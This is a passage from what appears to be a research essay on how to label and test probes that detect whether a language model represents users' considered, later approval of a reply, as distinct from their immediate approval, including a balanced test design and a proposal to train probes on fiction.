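None of the studies above labels its cases by considered approval. Holmov and colleagues use the model's own answers as labels, and Sen Sharma and colleagues use the steps in the prompt. Kwon comes closest by pointing out that the reply people want isn't always the right one, and that a warm reader might still offer a gentle note. But the experiments measure only whether the reply fits what the sender wanted at the time.

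It is also hard to write a rule for classifying cases under this concept. The novelist might be grateful for the praise that evening, annoyed when the agent points out the plot hole, and grateful again once the book has sold. A tester would have to specify when she reflects and what she knows by then.

One workable rule is to check whether users still approve of a reply a week later, after seeing how things turned out. If the test set has equal numbers of each combination of immediate and later approval, a probe that detects only immediate approval would score 50% at predicting later approval. A perfect detector of what the user asked for would also score 50%, as long as the tester balanced the requests too. The model has no access to the outcome, so the tester should choose cases where a careful reader could have predicted the regret from the conversation.

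Stories would be an easier place to start, because fiction often describes people who get what they asked for and regret it. If a probe trained on such characters also predicted users' later verdicts, the model would probably be reusing a concept from pretraining, and the 30% forecast that considered approval is decodable would look too low. These studies give no evidence for or against that low forecast. Until someone runs such a test, a probe trained on users' immediate ratings should count only as a detector of immediate approval.
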